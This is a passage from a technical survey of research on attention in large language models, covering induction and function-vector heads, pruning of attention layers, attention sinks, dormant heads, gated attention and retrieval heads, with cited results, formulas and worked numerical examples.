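The older case for induction heads rested partly on a different measure of in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* compared a model's error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th, because a model that uses context should improve as it reads. In most of the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, removing induction heads harmed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, whereas removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy. The measure can also mislead, since *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found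 that removing most other heads appeared to improve it. One explanation it offers is that a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

### Whether induction heads come first

The correlation between the two scores may come from training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at different points in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, but no heads changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, though they note that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They also considered whether heads that seem to switch are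 doing several jobs at once, but this explanation fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models need the early stage. The paper compares a billion-parameter model trained in the usual way with another that received no training signal for tokens it could predict by induction, 31.7% of the total. After 5,000 steps, the second model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the first. A control model that lost the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so losing training signal alone doesn't explain the difference.

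The model with suppressed copying still learned from examples. At the end of training, it averaged 19.5% on 34 abstractive tasks, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues kept the correct answer out of the examples, it outperformed the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed in it and mattered. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

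So induction heads usually come first, but models apparently don't need many strong ones to develop function-vector heads. Some weak prefix matching survived, and accuracy was low in both models, so the experiment doesn't rule out that induction heads play a smaller role, or that a normally trained model uses them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes an intermediate case, where models learn from examples to add one to every sum. The heads responsible form a circuit like the one for induction, but they carry the instruction to add one where an ordinary induction head would carry a token.

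### Tests on newer and larger models

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between function-vector heads and induction heads in three models: an ordinary one, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more harm to the measure based on token position. The last two models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so architecture as well as size can change the balance between the two kinds of head.

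Language models can still benefit from repetition in text after losing their strongest induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the top five from each of several models and measured how much less the models benefited from seeing random text a second time. The reduction ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2 large to 63.7%, and the second smallest was 4.7% in GPT-2 medium. The paper attributes the small reductions to compensation by other heads. However, five heads are 3.5% of the heads in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.7% of those in GPT-2 large, so the larger model may have had more induction heads left.

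Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, tested models as large as Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, and their results look more favourable to induction heads. Removing the top 3% greatly reduced accuracy, mainly because the models stopped answering with labels from the examples. But Yang and colleagues defined induction heads by their attention to the labels in task prompts and didn't test them on random sequences. That definition would include many function-vector heads, so the result can't show which kind of head the accuracy depends on.

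The evidence is thinner at around 70 billion parameters. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, where only a few heads had a measurable effect on the answer. For the same task, function vectors from multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles to those from open-ended prompts. They did not compare the effects of removing induction heads and function-vector heads.

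The evidence so far favors the view that induction heads precede and overlap with the heads that contribute most to few-shot performance, at least when the answer isn't in the prompt. Attention to earlier labels clearly matters when a model has to learn an arbitrary labelling, but the tests that show this don't distinguish between the two kinds of head. It is a guess that the conclusion extends to OPT-66B, because the test that protects overlapping heads was only run on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

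Neither induction heads nor function-vector heads are likely to account for most of the 1,380 or so heads that remain in OPT-66B after 70% removal. The top 2% of its heads would be 92 heads, so the two groups together would make up at most 184 of the survivors, or about 13%. The 2% cut is a convention, and Yang and colleagues found no sharp boundary when they varied theirs between 1% and 10%. But even with a 10% cut for each kind and no overlap, at least a third of the surviving heads would belong to neither group. Some of these may be retrieval heads, which copy needed facts from the prompt. OPT-66B also needs roughly as many heads when the prompt contains no examples, even though function-vector heads then have no demonstrated task to summarise.

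## Dropping whole attention layers from Llama-2 models

Bansal and colleagues removed individual heads but whole MLP layers, so they couldn't tell which kind of layer a model needs more. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared them more evenly by removing whole attention layers, whole MLP layers and whole blocks from the same models. They dropped 32 of the 80 attention layers in Meta's Llama-2-70B with almost no loss of accuracy. Their revised version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), also explains why so many attention layers matter so little.

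### Scoring a layer by how much it changes the representation

If $x_t$ is the representation of token $t$ before an attention layer and $a_t$ is what the layer adds, the representation afterwards is $x_t + a_t$. He and colleagues compare the two with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The layer's importance score, averaged over $T$ tokens, is

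$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(x_t,\; x_t + a_t), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They computed the scores on 256 samples of web text, each 2,048 tokens long. Then they dropped the lowest-scoring layers in a single step, without retraining.

Suppose a token's representation is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Layer A adds $(0.4, -0.3)$, giving $(3.4, 3.7)$. The cosine similarity between input and output is $25/(5 \times 5.025) \approx 0.995$, so the score, which is one minus the similarity, is 0.005. Layer B adds $(4, -3)$, giving $(7, 1)$. The similarity is $25/(5 \times 7.071) \approx 0.707$, so the score is 0.293. The method would drop layer A first because its score is lower.

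The score has to include the skip connection, which carries $x_t$ past the layer unchanged. Both layers in the example add a vector at right angles to the input, so comparing $x_t$ with $a_t$ alone would give each layer a score of 1, even though layer A changes the input very little. He and colleagues tried the score without the skip connection on Mistral-7B, which has 32 blocks. With four attention layers dropped, average accuracy on four tests was 39.4%, compared with 65.0% when the score included the skip connection.

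With 12 attention layers dropped, Mistral-7B averaged 64.8% when the layers were chosen by cosine score and 39.4% when they were chosen at random. Recomputing the scores after each removal didn't help. With eight layers dropped that way, the average was 62.1%, compared with 66.9% when all eight were dropped at once.

Unlike the rankings for OPT-66B, this one doesn't draw on the test tasks, and He and colleagues used it for every test.

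### What the models lost

He et al. tested Llama-2-70B on eight multiple-choice tests. Seven cover common sense, science and reading, and the eighth, MMLU, consists of exam questions from many subjects. The intact model's average accuracy was 73.9%. The table gives the average after they dropped different numbers of layers or blocks.

| Number dropped, out of 80 | Attention layers | MLP layers | Whole blocks |
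|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 71.0 |
| 8 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |
| 16 | 73.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 |
| 32 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 |
| 40 | 71.5 | – | – |
| 48 | 66.9 | – | – |

Dropping 40 attention layers, half the total, lowers the score from 73.9% to 71.5%. The abstract of the 2024 paper gives this loss as 2.4%, which is the drop in percentage points; the loss relative to the original score is 3.2%. Guessing would average about 37.5% on these tests, so dropping 40 layers removes about 7% of the model's advantage over guessing, and dropping 48 removes about 19%. If a loss of two points is acceptable, at least 40% of the attention layers can be dropped.

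Scores on the averaged tests fall by very different amounts. Dropping 48 attention layers instead of 32 lowers MMLU from 68.4% to 56.8%, but Winogrande only from 83.5% to 81.0%.

Attention layers are smaller than MLP layers, but size alone doesn't explain why they are easier to drop. In Mistral-7B, eight MLP layers hold about 1.4 billion parameters and eight attention layers about 0.3 billion. If the ratio is similar in Llama-2-70B, four MLP layers have about as many parameters as 16 to 20 attention layers. Dropping four MLP layers from Llama-2-70B lowers performance by 0.7 points, while dropping 16 attention layers lowers it by 0.1.

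In Llama-2-13B, dropping 20 of the 40 attention layers lowered average accuracy from 68.2% to 64.9%. When He and colleagues ranked attention and MLP layers together, about the first 18 layers their method removed were all attention layers. With 31 layers of both kinds removed, the model kept 90% of its MMLU score.

Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) found similar results in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, where they skipped the last third of the attention layers without scoring them. Llama-2-13B's average on four tests fell from 58.5% to 56.8%, compared with 48.2% when they skipped the last third of the MLP layers. The average understates the damage, because accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 3.2 points while the other three tests fell by an average of 3.4 points. Although skipping MLP layers did more harm on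 average, skipping attention layers did more harm on MMLU, both for Llama-2-13B (51.3% against 53.4%) and for Llama-2-7B.

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, reran the cosine method on Llama-2-13B. Dropping 16 attention layers lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping 20 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 14.73. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, expressed roughly as a number of equally likely options. The increase means the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text, even though He and colleagues measured a loss of only 3.3 points on multiple-choice tests. Brief further training lowered perplexity to 6.27, but it used text from the same Wikipedia collection, so some of the recovery may not carry over to other text.

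A rerun on Mistral-7B agrees less well with the results of He and colleagues. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025), average accuracy on eight tests fell from 70.2% to 69.4% with eight attention layers dropped, to 66.5% with 12, and to 52.9% with 16, when MMLU accuracy was no better than guessing. On the four tests that He and colleagues used to compare scoring methods, the rerun averages about 50% with 16 layers dropped, while they reported 63.4%. The two groups used different numbers of examples in some prompts, but that seems unlikely to account for 13 points. The claim that half of a model's attention layers are dispensable is therefore less secure for Mistral-7B than for the Llama-2 models.

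Dropping an attention layer also frees its entire KV cache. Dropping half of Llama-2-13B's attention layers cut the cache for 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each from 52 GB to 26 GB. Llama-2-70B generated text 48% faster with half of its attention layers dropped.

### Where the droppable layers are and why they do so little

The lowest-scoring attention layers are mostly deep in the model, but they generally don't include the last ones. In Llama-2-13B, Saikumar and Varghese found that the 16 lowest-scoring were layers 24 to 39 out of 40. In the original LLaMA-13B, however, the method chose layers 25 to 40. Tyukin and colleagues found that the last block of each Llama-2 model they tested changes the representation more than the blocks before it. But when they skipped a third of Llama-2-13B's attention layers, accuracy was 56.8% whether or not the last layer was among them. Their similarity measure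 covers the whole block, so most of the change in the last block may come from its MLP layer.

In 2026, He and colleagues proposed three causes of this redundancy: sparse attention patterns, over-smoothed token representations, and small attention outputs.

A sparse pattern puts almost all of a token's attention on a few other tokens. The layer can then bring in information only from those tokens, and sink tokens often provide almost none.

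Over-smoothing means that the representations of different tokens have become alike. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) explains how this makes attention less selective. Queries and keys are linear functions of the representations, so if the representations are nearly identical, every query matches every key about equally well. The softmax then produces nearly equal weights, so each token receives close to a plain average of the values and the layer can no longer pick out a particular earlier token.

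Sparse attention predicts that the weights concentrate on a few tokens, and over-smoothing that they spread evenly. They can't both describe the same head on the same input, but they may apply to different heads or layers.

The evidence for small outputs is more direct. Saikumar and Varghese divided the length of each attention layer's output by the length of the representation it received in LLaMA-13B. The ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, 0.3 in layers 5 to 16, below 0.15 after layer 22, and 0.08 in layer 40. A formula in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) connects these ratios to the importance score. If $a_\perp$ is the part of the layer's output at right angles to its input, then for small outputs

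$$S \approx \frac{\lVert a_\perp\rVert^2}{2\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 0.08 therefore limits the score to about 0.003, whatever direction the output has.

A low score doesn't guarantee a small output. A layer that adds $(3, 4)$ to the representation $(3, 4)$ doubles the representation's length without changing its direction, so the layer scores zero. Saikumar and Varghese overlook this case when they argue that a cosine similarity near 1 forces the output towards zero. They base their conclusion about LLaMA-13B on the measured ratios, not on this argument.

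The ratios could fall because the outputs shrink or because the representation grows. Saikumar and Varghese favour the first explanation and suggest that deep attention layers learn to suppress themselves during training. But each layer adds to the representation, and if it grows with depth, an output of the same size changes it less. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) cites evidence that growing variance makes deep layers ineffective. Learned suppression also can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues found the redundancy in randomly initialised models too.

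Which layers can be dropped is partly predictable from the weights alone. Saikumar and Varghese multiplied each layer's query matrix by its transposed key matrix and ranked the layers by the size of the product. A very small product makes all the matching scores close to zero, so attention becomes nearly uniform. For Llama-2-13B, they chose 14 of the 16 layers that the cosine method chose, without running any text through the model. This gives some support to the idea that near-uniform attention is one reason layers can be dropped, although a layer can have a smaller product than its neighbours and still attend selectively.

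### How a model can lose these layers and still depend on attention

A droppable attention layer is stronger evidence of redundancy than the same number of droppable heads spread across the model. If researchers remove only some of a layer's heads, the remaining heads may duplicate the removed ones or produce the one output that later layers need. Dropping the whole layer leaves nothing at that depth to move information between tokens. The 32 attention layers that can be dropped from Llama-2-70B contain 2,048 of its 5,120 heads, so at least 40% of the heads can be pruned on these tests. Choosing heads individually would probably raise that fraction. Other layers may compensate for the missing ones, so the result doesn't show that the dropped layers did nothing in the intact model.

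The result also doesn't show that the model could work without attention, because the remaining layers include most of the early ones, where attention has the largest effect. Information those layers bring in from other tokens stays in the representation, so a token may already hold most of the context it needs when it reaches the deeper layers.

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested this idea on four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters and 32 layers each. They changed the representations of all earlier tokens from a chosen layer onwards but left the current token alone. In one version, they froze the earlier tokens, so every later layer read the same copy of them. Three of the models could still name capital cities about as well as before when the freeze covered the top half of the layers. In a harsher version, they replaced the earlier tokens' representations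 with random vectors of the same length, and accuracy held only when they did this in roughly the top 30% of the layers.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also took the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the representation of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt. The model answered "Paris" when they made the swap in its lower part, but it still answered "Rome" when they made the swap in the top third, because the information about Italy had already moved to later tokens. They take their results as a sign that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it mainly within the current one.

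This account would explain why the deeper attention layers are the easiest to drop. It also fits OPT-66B, whose important heads are mostly in the middle layers. But the boundary between the phases depends on the model and the task. On SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a paragraph, Mistral-7B matched its normal accuracy only when the freeze began after layer 30. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz didn't test models above 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the boundary falls at a similar relative depth in Llama-2-70B.

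Some of the loss from dropping attention layers may be unrelated to moving information between tokens. Erdogan and colleagues replaced attention layers in Mistral-7B with a fixed linear function of each token's own representation, which can't use information from other tokens. The model averaged 68.3% with 12 layers replaced and 66.5% with 12 layers dropped. Replacement therefore recovered almost half of the loss. However, they used a different score to choose which layers to replace, so part of the improvement may come from a better choice of layers.

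Other tasks do need attention in the deeper layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested a mathematical language model on sums such as "1+2+3=". Freezing the representations of earlier tokens from the middle layer onward did little harm, but skipping attention in the deeper layers reduced accuracy to chance in every case they tried. The model could use representations of the numbers from earlier layers, but it still had to attend to them in the deeper layers.

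Dropping attention layers can also hurt performance on long prompts. He et al. tested a long-context version of Llama-2-7B on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, using prompts of 2,000 to 14,000 tokens that included examples. Dropping two of the model's 32 attention layers barely changed average accuracy (65.6% to 65.4%), but dropping eight lowered it to 48.0%. They describe this as maintaining performance, which is hard to accept for a loss of 17.6 points, though dropping eight MLP layers lowered accuracy further, to 39.0%.

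## Heads that attend to the first token and output almost nothing

He et al. listed concentrated attention on sink tokens among the causes of redundant attention layers. The same pattern explains much of the redundancy among individual heads. But many heads that are dormant on one input produce a large output on another, so deleting them permanently is much riskier than zeroing them on a single input.

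### Why attention collects on the first token

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is useful. Putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero is harmless because the head then outputs almost nothing.

Take a head that can attend to four tokens with value vectors $(0.01, 0)$, $(3, 4)$, $(4, -3)$ and $(0, 5)$. Spreading the attention evenly gives an output of about $(1.75, 1.5)$, which has length 2.3 and changes the representation whether or not the information is useful. Putting 97% of the weight on the first token gives

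$$0.97\,(0.01, 0) + 0.01\,(3, 4) + 0.01\,(4, -3) + 0.01\,(0, 5) \approx (0.08,\ 0.06)$$

This output has length 0.1. If the same head instead put 94% of its weight on the second token and 4% on the first, the output would be about $(2.86, 3.78)$, which is 47 times as long.

The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. It still gets high matching scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Any token can become a sink by coming first, and full stops also act as sinks in some models. Researchers noticed a similar pattern in BERT in 2019, where many heads attended almost entirely to a separator token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) credits that work with the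 idea that such a head performs a "no-op", or does nothing.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic task to show how training produces sinks. Each sequence begins with a start token, followed by characters sampled according to how often they follow one another in Shakespeare. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger. An MLP layer can learn the ordinary character pairs, but the copying requires attention. In a trained one-layer model, the head attended to the preceding character at each trigger and to the start token everywhere else. Removing the attention layer broke the copying but did not affect the other predictions.

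Sinks and small value vectors reinforce each other during training. At ordinary characters, attending to real text makes the prediction worse, so training moves the weight towards the start token, whose value vector does less harm. As the start token gets more weight, its value vector affects the output more, so training shrinks that vector. Guo and colleagues saw both changes in OLMo-7B, which has published weights from many stages of training. When they replaced the softmax in the small model with a function that lets every weight be zero, the model learned the task without a sink.

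*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that attention sinks are unavoidable on a similar task, where a head must act only at a trigger. A one-layer softmax model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the paper proves only that at least one layer must do this at some position.

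### A head that is dormant on Wikipedia and active on code

Guo and colleagues found the same switching in Llama-2-7B. On Wikipedia articles, head 25 in layer 16 attends mainly to the first token, and zeroing it barely changes the model's error. On computer code from GitHub, it attends to other tokens, and zeroing it makes the model's predictions much worse. They report that many other heads also switch depending on the kind of text, though usually under conditions that are harder to describe.

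This head is redundant on Wikipedia articles but not overall. An engineer who used only Wikipedia articles to choose which heads to delete could easily delete this one and damage the model's ability to write code.

A head can also switch on and off within a single text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The head's average output over a page could be tiny even if the model depends on it at every apostrophe.

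### How many heads are inactive on a given input

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured head inactivity separately for each input in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared 12 scores, made up of six measures that each have a raw version and a version divided by the layer's average. The first two measures are the average attention weight on the first token and how concentrated the attention weights are. The next two are the length of the first token's value vector and the average length of the value vectors over all tokens. The last two are the average length of the head's output over all tokens and its length at the final token.

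The most successful score was the relative length of the output. For a text of $N$ tokens and a layer with $H$ heads, it is

$$s_h = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert A_h(X)_i\rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g=1}^{H}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert A_g(X)_i\rVert}$$

where $A_h(X)_i$ is the output of head $h$ at token $i$. A head with a score of 0.1 produces outputs a tenth as long as the average for its layer.

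Sandoval-Segura and colleagues rescored the heads for every test question and zeroed those that passed a threshold. They tried thresholds that zeroed up to about 30% of heads, then recorded the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The table gives the average over the 14 models.

| Test | Heads chosen by first-token attention | Heads chosen by the best other score |
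|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |

On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B could lose 8.6% of its heads when they were chosen by first-token attention and 17.1% when they were chosen by relative output length. First-token attention was the best score for only three models, and its lead was at most 1.2 percentage points.

The comparison somewhat favours the other scores, because the 12.2% figure uses whichever of 11 scores worked best for each model on the test itself. But relative output length was the best score for eight models, and it ranked in the top three for 13 models by a broader measure of performance. The size of a head's output is therefore a better sign of inactivity than its attention to the first token. Results for single models are less reliable. For example, when first-token attention was used to identify removable heads on PIQA, there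 were none in Llama-3.1-8B but 31% in the version trained to follow instructions.

First-token attention identifies dormant heads poorly, partly because the sink isn't always the first token. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo 2 models often use two sinks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.077 to select 15% of the heads of one OLMo 2 model on MMLU, so a head could count as dormant with 92% of its attention elsewhere. The weight on the sink also doesn't measure the size of the other tokens' value vectors. A head that puts 80% of its weight on a zero vector and 20% on a vector of length 50 produces an output of length 10.

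These experiments measure single answers to multiple-choice questions. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that when a model writes a longer answer, wrongly zeroing one head could spoil the rest of the text. Their best scoring method currently saves no computation because it needs the output of every head before any can be skipped.

### Removing sink heads permanently

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) permanently removed sink heads. They measured each head's average attention to the first token on MMLU questions and deleted the heads with the highest averages. They left the first and last blocks intact and did no further training. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

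| Model | Accuracy, intact | 12.5% removed | 25% removed | Perplexity, intact | 12.5% removed | 25% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% | 64.1% | 62.4% | 10.21 | 11.27 | 16.03 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.6% | – | 69.4% | 10.18 | – | 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 66.9% | 63.1% | 7.71 | 11.25 | 20.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% | 64.3% | 60.2% | 17.31 | 19.87 | 34.87 |

Removing 12.5% of heads lowers average accuracy by less than one percentage point in all three models tested at that level. Removing 25% lowers Llama-3.1-8B's average by 4.2 points, about 13% of its advantage over guessing, and raises its perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55. Its MMLU accuracy falls much more, from 65.3% to 52.4%.

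The best heads to remove depend on whether the pruned model is judged by perplexity or accuracy. Sok and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.1-8B with a version of Wanda adapted to delete whole heads. With 25% of heads removed, perplexity rose only to 10.75, but average accuracy fell to 57.2%. Their own method preserved multiple-choice accuracy better, but the pruned model predicted ordinary text much worse.

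The two studies of Llama-3.1-8B agree reasonably well. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected heads by first-token attention and could zero 8.6% of the model's heads before MMLU accuracy fell outside the 1% margin. Sok and colleagues permanently removed 12.5% of the heads, which lowered the MMLU score by 1.9 points.

Accuracy fell more on tasks that require written answers. Removing 12.5% of Qwen3-4B's heads lowered its multiple-choice average by only 0.6 points, but lowered its score from 86.1% to 31.7% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 75.0% to 54.3% on HumanEval, a programming test. The drop on GSM8K was smaller for other models, from 71.5% to 66.7% for Gemma-3-12B and from 49.1% to 44.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

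How Sok and colleagues chose the heads may explain part of this damage. They recorded attention at the start of the answer to a multiple-choice question, so a head that becomes active only while the model writes out a calculation would have looked dormant. They suggest that heads keep the same attention pattern whatever the input, though they say this needs more rigorous testing. The Llama-2-7B head that behaves differently on Wikipedia text and code is a counterexample.

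Sok and colleagues also found that sink heads are concentrated in the deeper layers, which fits the finding that deep attention layers are the easiest to drop. But when they removed 23 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 attention layers in order of average sink score, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing.

### Why larger models may have more sinks

Barbero and colleagues counted sink heads in three sizes of Llama 3.1, using 170 prompts. They classed a head as a sink head if its average attention to the first token exceeded 0.8. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the number of heads below that threshold.

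| Model | Total heads | Sink heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% | about 553 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% | about 1,357 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% | about 3,501 |

The share of sink heads rises with size, but so does the number of other heads. (Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the 405B model's attention goes to the first token in a typical prompt. That is a share of attention, whereas the 78.3% in the table is a share of heads.)

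Barbero and colleagues didn't remove the heads, so these shares don't measure how many heads can be pruned. In the 8B model, 46% of heads are sink heads by their definition, but when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose heads by their attention to the first token, they could zero only 8.6% without a noticeable loss on MMLU. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, since average attention to the first token falls as texts get longer. A head whose attention to the first token averages 0.8 could also be fully active on one token in five. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of heads that could be zeroed did not rise steadily with size.

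Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks do useful work by preventing over-mixing, an excessive exchange of information between tokens. Over-mixing can cause the over-smoothing that He and colleagues describe, and it lets a small change in one token affect many others. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on this sensitivity:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\,\bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

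The left side measures how much the final representation of token $j$ changes when the initial representation of token $i$ changes slightly. Each path is a chain of tokens from $i$ to $j$ through $L$ layers. The $\bar\alpha$ terms add up the attention weights of all heads at each step and account for the skip connection, and $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

Attention to the first token leaves less weight for the steps that carry a change from one token to another. These weights are multiplied together, so two steps with weights of 0.5 contribute 0.25 to the limit on the change's effect, while two with weights of 0.05 contribute 0.0025. The first token can't pass the change on because it never attends to later tokens. The limit grows with the number of layers, heads and tokens, so Barbero and colleagues expected stronger attention sinks in larger models and in models trained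 on longer texts.

One test of the idea changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model when the prompt had no start token. But leaving out the token also puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. In a small model trained with a fixed start token, removing the token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from the model working less well overall without the token.

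A second experiment avoids this problem. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text cut into pieces of different lengths. The models trained on 128-token pieces developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces developed many, and all the models reached similar error. The result supports the prediction about text length but doesn't test the one about model size.

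Even if sinks are useful, a head may not be needed on an input where it is dormant. Zeroing the head also prevents it from mixing information, so it preserves the benefit that Barbero and colleagues describe. Removing the head permanently, however, means it can't become active later. The remaining heads still rely on the sink token, so StreamingLLM and similar methods keep the first tokens in the KV cache.

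### Models that don't need a sink token

Newer designs give heads another way to output nothing. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the gate for head $h$ at a token with representation $x$ is

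$$g_h(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x w_h}}$$

where $w_h$ is a vector learned in training. As *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) points out, the attention weights still sum to one in this design. The head no longer needs a token with a near-zero value vector, however, because the gate can shrink the output directly.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared gates in models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. In the larger model, using a separate gate for each number in a head's output cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and raised the MMLU score from 58.8% to 60.8%. The gates were mostly close to shut, averaging 0.116. When Qiu and colleagues prevented them from falling below 0.5, attention to the first token stayed at 45.1%. When all heads shared the same gate values, it was 30.1%. Each head apparently needs to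 be able to shut off its own output to do without a sink.

Gating also helped when Qiu and colleagues extended their models to texts much longer than their training texts. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, and the ungated model scored 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that companies now deploy models with longer contexts and different architectures than those in these experiments.

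Dormant heads remain even when the sinks disappear. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that an ordinary sink works as a gate. If a head puts weight $a$ on a token with a zero value vector, its output is $1 - a$ times the weighted average of the other value vectors. In the example with four tokens, where $a$ is 0.97, the gate value is 0.03. They used the average gate value to compare how active heads were in Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B. All three models had some heads with consistently high values and many with very low ones.

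Fu and colleagues cite Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and Sok and colleagues as showing that models keep their accuracy with over 25% of heads zeroed. That claim is too strong, given the 12.2% average on MMLU and the losses in Llama-3.1-8B at 25%. A low average gate value also doesn't prove that a head can be removed. A gate that averages 0.05 could be fully open on one token in twenty, and even a nearly closed gate can let through a large output if the value vectors are long.

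Some of this inactivity may arise during training and hurt performance. Fu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters and found that activity became more uneven as training went on, with or without sinks. Penalizing uneven gate values within a layer made activity more even and improved performance in all three designs.

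## Retrieval heads and memory savings in long-context models

A head that looks dormant on short multiple-choice questions may be essential when a model has to find a fact thousands of tokens back. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) called the heads that do this retrieval heads and found that they make up only a small share of the heads in each model. This finding led engineers to ask whether the other heads need to store the whole text.

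### The needle test and the retrieval score

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a model receives a long text with one unrelated sentence (the needle) hidden in it, along with a question that only the needle answers. In one example, the needle recommends that visitors to San Francisco pick a sunny day and have a sandwich in Dolores Park. Wu and colleagues checked that the models couldn't answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt.

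A head gets credit for copying a token if the input token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model is writing. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, define the retrieval score as an average over all the tests. For head $h$ and $n$ tests, it is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of different tokens in the needle of test $i$ and $c_i$ is how many of them the head copies.

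Suppose the needle has ten different tokens and the model reproduces them all. Head A attends most to the matching token nine times, so it scores 0.9. Head B does so twice and otherwise attends most to the first token of the text, so it scores 0.2. Head C always attends most to the token just before the matching one, so it scores 0, even though it may help the model find the right sentence.

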